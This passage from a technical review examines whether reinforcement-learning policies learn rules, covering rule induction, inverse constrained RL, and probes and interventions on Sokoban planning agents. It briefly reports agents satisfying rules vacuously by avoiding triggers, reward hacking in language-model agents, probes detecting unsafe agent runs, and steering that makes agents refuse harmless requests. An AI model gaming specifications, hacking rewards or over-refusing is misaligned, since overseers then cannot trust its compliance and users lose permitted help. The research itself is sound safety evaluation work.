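*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a newer study that uses the same grid, has more than 200 rules in four categories, many of them about histories. It pools its main results across categories, so they don't show which category is hardest. The agent received a cost only at the moment it broke a rule, which also ended the episode. On the grid, training on this cost lowered violations only modestly compared with an agent that ignored the rules. On a robot navigation task, violations rose during training with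 two of the three algorithms tested.

They then trained a model to spread the cost over the steps that led to the violation, which cut the violation rate by up to a factor of four compared with using the true cost. When they removed only the spreading, performance was again similar to that with the true cost. This suggests that agents broke the constraint at least partly because the signal came too late to show which earlier step had mattered.

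However, spreading the cost can penalize actions that the rule allows, such as stepping on grass when the rule is "don't touch lava after you touch grass". The agent may then learn to avoid grass, which satisfies the rule vacuously. An average violation rate can't distinguish this agent from one that learned to avoid lava after touching grass.

Rules with deadlines involve both memory and delay. Goodall and Belardinelli's other Seaquest specification requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton has to count the steps, so it needs 31 states, compared with 5 for the longer specification about divers, oxygen and enemies. Their method kept violations of both specifications low, but it replaces risky actions with those of a backup policy, so the result doesn't show that the main policy had learned to count.

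Budgets have received more attention recently in agents built on language models. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) covers limits on tokens, tool calls and environment steps. The best budget-aware rewards improved compliance over task reward alone, but no single reward was best at all three of succeeding within the budget, staying within it and keeping any overrun small.

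The table compares these findings. The confidence column applies only to the failure observed in the named tasks, not to all rules of that kind.

| Kind of rule | Observed failure | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition that conflicts with the reward | Agents usually break it when they train on task reward alone | Bacchiani: 47 of 50 runs in Safe Interruptibility, and none with rewards built from the rule | High, with an exact optimum for comparison, but only one grid |
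| Prohibition that the best policy for the reward obeys | Some agents break it after too little training | Bacchiani: 27 of 50 runs fully successful in Whisky-and-Gold | High for this grid, since more training fixed it |
| Rule that applies only without supervision | Agents satisfy the specification in half of the episodes | Bacchiani: all 50 runs with task reward, and all 50 with sparse reward | High for the failure, lower for its cause under sparse reward |
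| Ordered task with hazards | Agents find no lawful policy without shaping | Bacchiani: 0 of 28 and 0 of 11 runs on the two Shield-RL grids | High for the whole formula, very low for any single clause |
| Obligation after a trigger | Agents avoid the trigger, so the obligation never applies | Bacchiani: every policy in Taxi, and 44 of 50 with sparse reward on FrozenLake | High for these grids |
| Physical limit left out of training | The robot often exceeds it, unless ordinary movement stays below it | Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues: joint position 38.60% against 6.45%, hip torque unchanged | Moderate, with one simulated policy per condition |
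| Limit that conflicts with the task | The robot still exceeds it after training on it | Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues: body speed, 11.58% of the time | Moderate, and the cause is clear |
| Strongly enforced movement rule | The agent obeys but does little of its task | Malomgré and Simoens: the right-hand rule in corridors, and the Ant with sparse rewards | Moderate for corridors, low for the exact Ant figures |
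| Budget, distance or sequence | Agents break all three kinds, with no reliable order among them | Yang and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | Low for any ranking |

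## Can the rules be recovered from a policy's behaviour?

So far, testers have taken rules from a specification and checked whether a policy follows them. Researchers can also start from a record of what the policy does and look for rules that account for it. If the rules they find match the specification, that seems like good evidence that the policy has learned them, though its strength depends on how many other sets of rules would fit the same record.

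The two main approaches are rule induction, which searches for rules that predict the agent's actions, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which searches for prohibitions that would explain why the agent passed up reward.

### Predicting the agent's actions

Rule induction starts with a list of states and the action the policy took in each. Suppose a policy crosses the running grid along row 3:

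| State | a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 | c3 | d3 | d2 | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | right | up | up | right | right | down | down | right |

The researcher then chooses predicates, the facts about a state that a rule may mention. Say these include what lies in the neighbouring cells and where the goal is. A program searches for a short list of rules that gives the right action in every state. One such list, read from the top until a rule applies, is

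```
up      if there is lava to the right
up      if there is an alarm to the right
down    if the goal is one column to the right and in a lower row
right   otherwise
```

This list gets all eight actions right, and so does one that replaces the top two rules with "up if in column b, below row 3". The two lists agree in every state because the lava and the alarm never move, but they imply very different things about what the policy has learned. Lava isn't part of the state the policy observes, so the policy can't be choosing actions by checking for lava, as the first list implies.

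Neither list includes the hazard at b4, although the agent passes directly below it at b3. The agent turns right at b3 whether or not b4 is dangerous, so the hazard is irrelevant to the search.

The choice of predicates strongly affects whether extracted rules still work when the map changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026, *From Black Box to Executable Logic*) extracted rules from a PPO agent on DoorKey, a grid task where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Nine rules about keys, doors and directions, learned on an 8 × 8 grid, had average returns of 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. Decision trees that used cell coordinates did as well as the rules on the 8 × 8 grid but had zero return on the other sizes. These returns are for the extracted rules, so finding out whether the network itself relies on keys and doors would require comparing its actions with the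 rules' actions on the new maps.

Researchers usually judge recovered rules by their fidelity, the share of states in which the rules and the policy choose the same action. Garrido-Merchán measured fidelity exactly on a smaller task by querying the network in all 16,944 reachable states. The main measure weights each state by how often the policy visits it, which suits predicting lost reward but hides mistakes in rare states. If the alarm is ringing in 2% of the states a policy visits, a rule list that is wrong in all of them can still have 98% fidelity. Similarly, the result of model checking the recovered program applies to the policy only where the two agree.

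A later stage of the method edits the rules to earn more reward, and in one experiment the edited program beat the network in all 15 training runs. The edits also make the program a less accurate description of the policy.

### How much do the rules explain?

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) tried rule induction on a harder grid task in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. In RWARE, a simulated warehouse, two robots share an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are due for delivery at any time. The researchers used inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. They expressed the rules in answer set programming, a language in which a solver works out which conclusions follow from a set of facts and rules.

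Each recorded step becomes one example, which lists the facts that held at that step, the action the robot took, and the other available actions. The rules should derive the action taken and none of the others. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. Some of the resulting rules are easy to understand, such as "move forward if carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north". Others are harder to understand, such as one that has the robot move forward if it is carrying a shelf that isn't due and the other robot is somewhere to the west.

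The main fidelity measure is the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules would have derived. In RWARE it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even then the rules did not account for most of the robots' actions.

Even that figure may overstate the rules' accuracy, because the activation rate ignores false alarms. On the running grid, the rule "always go right" has an activation rate of 100% for "right" because it covers all four states where the agent moves right, even though it is wrong in the other four.

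The measure is more useful for comparing actions. The rules for loading a shelf had a much higher rate than those for moving, and they held up best when Veronese and colleagues tested the rules on larger grids and with fewer shelves due. They offer the plausible explanation that a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns but has no other way to load a shelf.

They ran the same analysis on a driving task, Intersection, and on Simple Adversary, in which two agents guard a landmark against a third. In several cases the recovered rules kept changing after the return had levelled off, and the paper concludes that the policies were still changing. This evidence is weak because the rules cover so little of the behaviour. The search may have found different partial descriptions of much the same policy. Comparing the policies' actions before and after the rules changed would show whether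 the policies had changed too.

### Applying mined rules to related situations

A rule can fit the recorded states perfectly and still be narrower than the designer wanted. LEGIBLE, a method presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, is used to find such gaps. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied it to deep Q-networks on six PAC-Man levels and five driving tasks.

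The method first records 600 episodes and estimates which features of the state affect the network's choices. It then mines positive rules for when the agent takes an action and negative rules for when it avoids one. It treats the action with the lowest Q-value in a state as the one the agent avoids. It keeps rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases. One rule from PAC-Man was "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

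Next, the method generalises each rule using symmetries supplied by the researchers. For example, rotating the wall rule extends it to east, south and west. Finally, the policy plays again while a program enforces the generalised rules, blocking moves into walls in all four directions. If this significantly raises the average reward, the policy had learned the rule in some situations but failed to apply it in related ones. Enforcing the generalised wall rule had this effect on two levels. For some other directions, the networks had learned to avoid walls only under extra conditions.

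In PAC-Man, between 8% and 16% of the rule sets exposed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rule sets. The driving results are less convincing, because the figures were 5% to 16% and random rules did better on three of the five tasks. Up to 5% of rule sets that have no effect can also pass the test at its significance threshold of 0.05, so the lowest of these figures could be due to chance.

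Enforcing a combination of the useful rules helped more than extra training. On the full-sized PAC-Man level with capsules, enforcing the rules raised the average reward from 1,590 to 2,014, while doubling the training time resulted in an average of 1,552.

A weakness in this sense is a missed chance to earn reward, so LEGIBLE can miss broken rules. Suppose an agent avoids lava to its right but walks into lava below it, which is a shortcut. Enforcing the rotated rule, to avoid lava below, would lower the agent's reward, so LEGIBLE would report no weakness. To test a specification, the researcher could still mine rules and apply symmetries to them, but count violations with a monitor instead of comparing rewards.

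### Similar rules, different actions

Researchers sometimes compare two policies by comparing the rules recovered from them. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, September 2026) tests whether this works on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

The state is four continuous numbers. Liu divided the range of each into four bins, which makes 4⁴ = 256 boxes. Liu then trained eight policies from different random seeds. A rule pairs a box with an action. It enters a policy's rule bank if the agent took that action in that box at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits to the box.

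The overlap between two banks is the number of rules in both divided by the number in either. Two banks of 100 rules with 72 in common would score 72/128, or 0.56, which was also the average over all 28 pairs of policies. Liu compared the actions of one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. Both banks had a rule for 77 of the boxes, and all 77 matched. But on 10,000 fresh states, half from each policy's own runs, the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Guessing each policy's more common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

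Liu seems right to conclude that overlap is not a substitute for measuring behaviour. It is less clear why the two differ. Each box contains many states, so policies can share a rule for the box and differ in most of the states inside it. The policies also spent their time in different states. In the states one policy visited, the other pushed the same way almost every time.

Two more things could have widened the gap. First, the rules came from logs of training, when the agents still chose actions partly at random, while the agreement test used the finished policies' preferred actions. On another task, Acrobot, rebuilding the rules from the preferred actions raised the average return of a policy that combined all eight banks from −443 to −142. Second, one policy in the pair reached the maximum score of 500, while the other, the worst of the eight, averaged about 131, so it isn't surprising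 that they acted differently.

These results don't come from a grid world, where part of the problem wouldn't arise. In the running grid example, a rule can name the exact state, including the water and the alarm, so two lookup tables that share a rule for a state agree in that state. The problem returns when a predicate such as "near lava" groups many cells. CartPole also had no specification to recover, so the study measures how well rules describe behaviour and doesn't show whether a prohibition can be found this way.

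### Explaining a detour

Prohibitions are hard to find by predicting actions, because an agent that obeys one does something else. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses the reward to infer them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The nearer bridge has a lion on it, so an expert takes the longer route, although the reward favours the shorter one. An observer who sees this choice can infer that something is wrong with the nearer bridge without seeing what happens there.

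The method needs the reward, a model or simulator of the task, and runs from an agent that obeys the unknown rules. It assumes that the agent prefers routes with higher returns, and in the usual version the probability of a route is proportional to

exp(β × return)

if the route is allowed, and zero if it contains anything forbidden. A larger β means a more consistent agent. The method then looks for the prohibitions that make the observed runs most probable.

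On the running grid, the agent along row 3 earns 2, while the route through the lava would have earned 6 and the route past the alarm 4. To keep the sums short, suppose these are the only three routes and β is 1:

| Forbidden cells | Probability of the observed route |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| c2 (alarm) | 1.8% |
| c1 (lava) | 11.9% |
| c1 and c2 | 100% |

A search that adds one prohibition at a time picks c1 first, because forbidding it explains the most, and then c2. It stops there because forbidding any other cell would explain nothing more. Anwar and colleagues credit this step-by-step search to Scobee and Sastry and replace it with a neural network for tasks with too many states to list. Their version also favours the smallest set of prohibitions that fits. Some methods get the alternatives from data instead of a simulator. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality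 and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes the two datasets usually used, one of expert runs and one of runs from policies that may break the constraints.

The rules recovered for the grid are stricter than the specification, which allows lava after water and an alarm followed by a reset. More data can make the lava rule disappear. If the agent sometimes takes the other lawful route, visiting the water and then crossing the lava, forbidding c1 would give that run a probability of zero, so the method can't forbid c1. The researcher has to add "has visited water" to the state, as the designer did for training. The method can then forbid going right at b1 before the water and allow it afterwards.

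The inferred constraints also depend on the reward the researcher supplies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same runs, which is why these methods assume a known reward. If that reward includes a large enough penalty for lava, the detour is the route with the highest reward, so no prohibition is needed to explain it. If the researcher leaves the penalty out, the same detour looks like a strict rule, even when the agent would cross the lava if the way round were longer.

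A trained policy may also take a detour because it never found the shortcut. An agent that had no information about lava or alarms but happened to settle on row 3 would produce exactly the table above.

### When the rule makes no difference

The hazard at b4 lies off every short route from a1, so a policy trained with the hazard rule and one trained without it can make identical moves. No method based only on those moves can tell the two policies apart, which is the main limit of this approach.

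Starting the agent elsewhere doesn't help much. Even from a4, beside the hazard at b4, the route through the hazard and the route around it through a3 both take seven moves, so an agent that goes down may be obeying a rule or breaking a tie. If the goal were at c4 instead, the route through the hazard would take two moves and the route around it four. An agent that still went around would be giving up reward, which is the evidence the method needs.

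In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use demonstrations from agents that have different goals but the same constraints. The constraints limit average costs, so any mixture of safe policies is also safe. They prove that only these mixtures are certain to be safe, because for any other policy, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but rules that policy out. More varied goals let them certify a larger set of policies as safe. A policy trained for one fixed goal can't provide this variety, so a tester has to change its starting state or its map instead. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) define a set of feasible constraints, which suits the problem better than a single answer.

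Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, begin by forbidding everything the experts never visited. In their navigation example, the experts travel along the bottom of a square and then up the right-hand side, so the first set of rules forbids the rest of the square and its edges. They then train a new agent under these rules and drop the ones it rarely breaks, which leaves a single forbidden block on the direct route. Dropping rules this way makes the set much easier to read, but it would also delete the hazard rule at b4, since an agent seeking reward has no reason to go there.

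The recovered rules also depended on the task they were learned from. In simulation, a robot had to avoid the same kind of hazard while either reaching a target or pushing a box to one. On the reaching task, replacing the rules learned there with rules learned from pushing cut the cost of unsafe behaviour from 27.9 to 4.5, but it also cut the reward from 13.9 to 0.5. On the pushing task, using the rules learned from reaching roughly doubled the cost, from 26.2 to 54.5. The pushing rules were too strict for reaching and the reaching rules were too lenient for pushing, although the real constraint was the same.

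The way the agent moves also limits what can be recovered. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe runs can't distinguish states where failure has happened from states where it has become inevitable. An agent that never fails never enters either kind of state, so forbidding both leaves its best policies unchanged. In the earlier example of a slope beside an unsafe area, the method would forbid the slope too, which is sensible for the robot that produced the data but needlessly strict for one with better grip. The problem doesn't arise in the running grid example, because an agent beside a hazard can always step away.

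### Comparing recovered rules with a specification

A researcher can compare the recovered rules with the specification to find states where the two differ. The next step is to run the policy from those states, since the recovered rules may not describe it correctly. The examples below come from different policies on the running example's grid.

| Difference | Example | New state to try | What the result means |
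|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nothing about the hazard at b4 | a4, with the goal moved to c4 if the policy can take a new goal | Entering b4 shows that the policy lacks the rule, and going round is evidence that it has it |
| Extra rule | "Visit e3 before the goal", from the policy that always passes that way | e2, with the alarm silent | Going straight down to the goal shows that the rule only described a habitual route |
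| Scope too broad | "Never enter lava" | b1, after visiting water | Taking seven moves instead of three confirms that the policy is stricter than it needs to be, which breaks no rule but loses reward |
| Scope too narrow | "Don't go right into lava" | c2, before visiting water | Going down into the lava breaks the specification |

Rules recovered from a policy's behaviour should be tested on states that the rule search didn't use, because the search chose the rules to fit those it used. As in any test of a policy, each rule needs its own count of violations and of opportunities to violate it. Showing that the network represents a rule still requires evidence from its activations.

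For a policy that sees the whole map, the new states should include new maps. As long as the lava stays at c1, the rules "lava to the right" and "at b1" apply in the same cell, so trying more starting cells cannot distinguish them.

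## Do policies work out consequences internally?

A network that goes around the alarm at c2 may compute where the shortcut leads, or it may have a stored reaction, such as "with an alarm to the right, go up". It could also start with a quick reaction and correct it after further computation.

Several tests help to distinguish stored reactions from lookahead. A stored reaction should fail on a new map where the usual move has an unusual consequence several steps later. Lookahead takes computation, so an agent that relies on it should do better with extra time before its first move, and should need more time when the consequence is further away. Its network's activations, the numbers computed between observation and action, should encode future moves before the agent makes them.

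Behaviour alone can mislead researchers about whether an agent plans. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined transformers that learn a new task from the experience in their input and found signs of neither standard value learning nor model-based planning, although earlier researchers had inferred planning from how similar agents behaved.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some fact. A researcher records the activations g at many moments, labels each record with the right answer, and fits a vector w for each possible answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score w · g. If it predicts accurately on new runs, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to read.

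An intervention changes the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. One simple method adds the vector for a different answer to g and lets the agent continue.

A probe can decode a fact from a network even if the network's actions don't depend on it. The probe may also have detected something that merely tends to occur alongside the fact, and a powerful probe could compute the answer itself. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and training the same kind of probe on the raw observation for comparison. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses a decoder that predicts every step of a plan at once, so it can't base later steps on its own earlier predictions.

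### A game with irreversible mistakes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets by walking into them and can't pull them. If a box is in a corner, with walls to its left and above it, the walls stop it from moving left or up. The agent can't push it right or down either, because it would have to stand where the walls are. Unless the corner is a target, the agent can no longer solve the level.

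Some cells outside the corners also leave a box unable to reach a target. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) describes how a solver finds every such cell by pulling a box backwards from the targets and identifying the cells it never reaches. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. It receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing, and loses 0.01 per step. It has no built-in simulator or search procedure. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Information passes between neighbouring squares, and the network makes three passes through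 its layers, called ticks, before each move. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

They probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Since "never" is right for most squares, a probe could be very accurate by always giving that answer. They therefore used macro F1, which scores each answer for both misses and false alarms and averages the five scores. The second layer's results, averaged here from the published scores for each answer, are:

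| Probe's input | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory at 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board at 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw board at one square is an easy baseline to beat because it shows only what is on that square. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. Widening the view of the memory adds little, which suggests that the network stores each planned move at the square where it will happen.

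Another failed hypothesis was that the network stores its plan as a list of moves. If it did, probes should be able to read off the action it will take three or ten steps later, but they did only slightly better than the raw-board baseline, even when given a layer's entire memory.

### How plans change before the agent moves

The probe's answers for all the squares form a map of arrows. Bush and colleagues watched the arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, often along several routes at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked. A few ticks later, they followed a longer route that worked.

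The researchers also added and removed walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five published examples. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in only three of five. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often the arrows adapt in either case.

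Tests that give the network extra computation before it moves provide firmer evidence. In one set of 200 levels, a box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it could move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers first held it still for a few steps while the network kept running.

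The agent also needed a longer delay for longer corridors. In a similar set of levels, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 2, two extra steps for length 10, and three for length 14. A stored reaction wouldn't improve with waiting in this way. But the agent's first move in the long corridors does look like a reaction, so this network seems to combine a quick default move with slower lookahead that can override it.

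Bush and colleagues also found that the plan probes became accurate at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time. This is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together early in training.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the agent's memory of squares along the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

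| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one set to another. Perhaps any large disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The box results in layer 3 are the most convincing because random changes there had almost no effect. Each set of 200 levels also contained only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

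Other interventions helped the agent. Adding an arrow into the corridor could lead it to immediately solve the corridor levels that it always failed without extra time. This is good evidence that the arrows guide behaviour, because damage to the network would be unlikely to produce a correct solution.

The same study shows why probe accuracy isn't enough. In a version of the network with nine layers and one tick per move, probes read box pushes slightly more accurately from layer 8 than from layer 6, but interventions on box pushes worked much better in layer 6. Layer 8 may hold a copy of a decision the network has already made.

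It is unclear how far the findings extend beyond Sokoban. In Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food and avoids ghosts, the original probe for the agent's movements found little, but after trying alternatives, the researchers could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They describe this result as preliminary.

### Harder tests and a disagreement about search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test on their own DRC network. They used difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones, and checked at thousands of individual steps whether changing the activations altered the agent's action as intended.

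| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intervention worked, average | Intervention worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe could predict the next box fairly well, but changing that prediction rarely changed the agent's choice. The best-case column is more lenient than the average because it counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock.

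The box interventions mostly failed when they would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. The network may reject harmful plans, but the interventions could also have failed because Taufeeque and colleagues changed only one square at a time. As they point out, the rest of the memory still held the old plan, which contradicted the change.

The agent sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these loops started in the first five moves, and holding the agent still for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. The plan also improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. Training seems to have favoured loops because they give the network time to compute before it makes an irreversible push.

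The two groups disagreed about search. Bush and colleagues thought the network's process strongly resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, and the extra time a level needed didn't correlate with how much work a standard search program did on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

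A later study of the network's weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly resolves this. It found that particular numbers in each square's memory, called path channels, each directly represent planned moves in one direction. Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. At walls and other obstacles, the network writes negative values into the path channels. The same weights carry those values back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.

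When two routes compete, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins. A shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, not because the strength measures route length. So the network holds competing plans at once, which the 2024 study hadn't found, but it chooses between them by something closer to a race than a comparison of returns. Whether that counts as search depends partly on how search is defined.

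To test whether the path channels matter, the researchers erased the information that channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The main findings also held in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

The 2025 paper describes the earlier probes as predictive rather than causal. That description is fair for the agent's own moves, where directly changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using the probe worked 20.7%. But it is too harsh for box pushes, where the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error.

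Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether a team of AI agents could rediscover the original results. They gave the team a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents plan, but withheld the findings. On average, the team recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the original paper. It did best on the probing results and worse on interventions, and it missed the two-way planning. The language models' training data could have included the 2025 paper, although other systems built on similar models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

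### Representing physics and representing a rule

These studies show that a network trained only on reward can represent its future moves and some of their effects, but not that it represents a prohibition. In Sokoban, the agent can't walk through a wall, so a network that plans around walls has learned how the game works. The agent can push a box into a corner, but it usually loses the reward for finishing if it does, so it has reason to avoid corners even without a prohibition. Nothing in Sokoban corresponds to the lava on the running example's grid, which the agent can enter, gains by entering, and must not enter before visiting water.

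A "never" label means the probe predicts that the agent won't step onto a square again. The square could be a wall, out of the way, or forbidden by a rule. A probe that labels the lava "never" has found part of the agent's plan, which may or may not depend on a rule.

No published work seems to test for a prohibition inside a grid-world policy. The closest work examines whether networks track the kind of state that a monitor uses. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden automaton. Each symbol moves the automaton to a new state. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and it chooses about half of the symbols. It earns a reward only if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

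In one task, the agent has to finish with an even number of 1s. The network was able to represent whether the count was odd or even, since it learned to do so perfectly when Allchin trained it on the right answers. When trained with PPO on reward alone, it reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, compared with 67% for random play, and a probe recovered the state only partially.

Networks had particular trouble with permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The probe failed on 86 of these 103 automata. Most of the agents in these failures earned poor reward, but a few earned high reward without representing the state. The lava and alarm monitors aren't permutation automata. In the lava monitor, for example, visiting water leads to "satisfied" whether the rule was pending or already satisfied. This is only mildly reassuring, because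 networks failed on some other automata too. Allchin's agents also needed the state to earn their reward, whereas task reward alone gives an agent no reason to track the lava rule.

Work on language models comes closer to studying prohibitions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that linear probes could detect unsafe runs by language-model agents. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), probes responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". Changing activations made agents refuse harmful requests more often, but could also make them refuse harmless ones. A network could react to a dangerous subject without representing which actions a rule forbids.

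### An experiment with lava

To test whether a policy encodes a prohibition, researchers need to change whether an action is forbidden while keeping the map and physics the same. The lava rule allows this because stepping onto lava works the same way before and after the agent visits water.

Researchers could train a network with memory on random maps, penalizing it for entering lava before the agent has visited water or triggered a second event, such as picking up a permit. The network would see the map but would have to remember whether the agent had visited water. The researchers would train a probe to distinguish "lava forbidden" from "lava allowed" on runs where visiting water lifts the restriction, then test it on runs where the permit does. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting more than whether the agent had visited water.

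The probe should train only on moments when the agent's remaining route avoids lava in both cases. Otherwise, it could succeed by decoding the agent's planned route.

Next, the researchers would place the agent on a map where crossing the lava saves several moves and change "forbidden" to "allowed" in its activations. If the network uses the rule, its planned route should switch to crossing the lava, and the agent should follow that route. Making the opposite change after the agent has visited water should send it around the lava. Neither change should affect its route on maps where crossing lava saves no moves.

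The experiment needs two controls. The first is to make random changes of the same size, which should not have these effects. The second is to train another network on the same maps without the penalty. That network may also record that it has visited water, but changing that record shouldn't alter its route.

Even if all this worked, the network might weigh the lava penalty against other losses of reward rather than treat lava as forbidden. To check, the researchers could make the detour so long that it loses more reward than the lava penalty. If training included detours that long and the agent still goes round, it is following the rule more strictly than its reward requires.

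## When does implicit reasoning break down?

The Sokoban agents in the previous section planned well on levels they had never seen, but most of those levels resembled the ones they trained on. On less familiar tasks, a policy can fail because it relied on stored reactions, didn't look far enough ahead, or planned competently around the wrong rule. A drop in the success rate doesn't show which cause was responsible.

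Most researchers who change the task measure only the agent's behaviour, so their results are direct evidence that performance breaks down but only indirect evidence about reasoning inside the network. Many also test whether agents pursue the right goal, which is different from obeying a prohibition.

### Changed maps

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced Absent Supervisor and Whisky-and-Gold, also includes a test with lava. The agent trains on a single map, where it crosses a lava lake by a bridge. On the test maps, the bridge is one cell further up or down. The agent's input shows every cell, so in principle it could notice the change and adjust.

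After a million training steps, two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the test maps. They behaved erratically, heading directly into the lava in some runs and pushing against one wall for the entire episode in others. The average return combines these outcomes, although only entering the lava breaks a rule.

Because the training map never changed, the lava cells had the same values in every input. The network could learn its route from the agent's position alone. When the lava moved, those inputs took on values that training had given the network no way to interpret, which may be why the agents behaved erratically instead of just following the old route. The result is direct evidence that moving a bridge by one cell can break a policy. It isn't evidence that lookahead broke down, because training on one map never required any. (Language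 models, which had very poor scores on this task before training, learned to do it well in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026).)

Training on many maps helps, but not if they all share a misleading pattern. On the grid below, a wall crosses the middle row, with gaps at c2 and f2.

```
3   .      .      .        goal    .      .
2   wall   wall   hazard   wall    wall   .
1   .      .      .        start   .      .

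    a      b      c        d       e      f
```

Reaching the goal earns 10, each move loses 1, and entering a hazard loses 5. Going left through c2 takes four moves and going right through f2 takes six. With the hazard at c2, the left route returns 1 and the right route returns 4, so the agent learns to go right. Suppose the training maps vary in other ways, but the hazards are always in the left half. "Avoid hazards" and "avoid the left half" then fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Moving the hazard separates them:

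| Hazard | Policy that avoids hazards | Policy that avoids the left half |
|---|---|---|
| At c2, as in training | Goes right, returns 4 | Goes right, returns 4 |
| At f2 | Goes left, returns 6 | Goes right into the hazard, returns −1 |
| None | Goes left, returns 6 | Goes right, returns 4 |

When the hazard is at f2, the shortest path to the goal also obeys the rule. If the agent enters the hazard, it can't be because the detour was too long. The map with no hazard also helps because the policy that avoids the left half breaks no rule there but takes an unnecessary detour.

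### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

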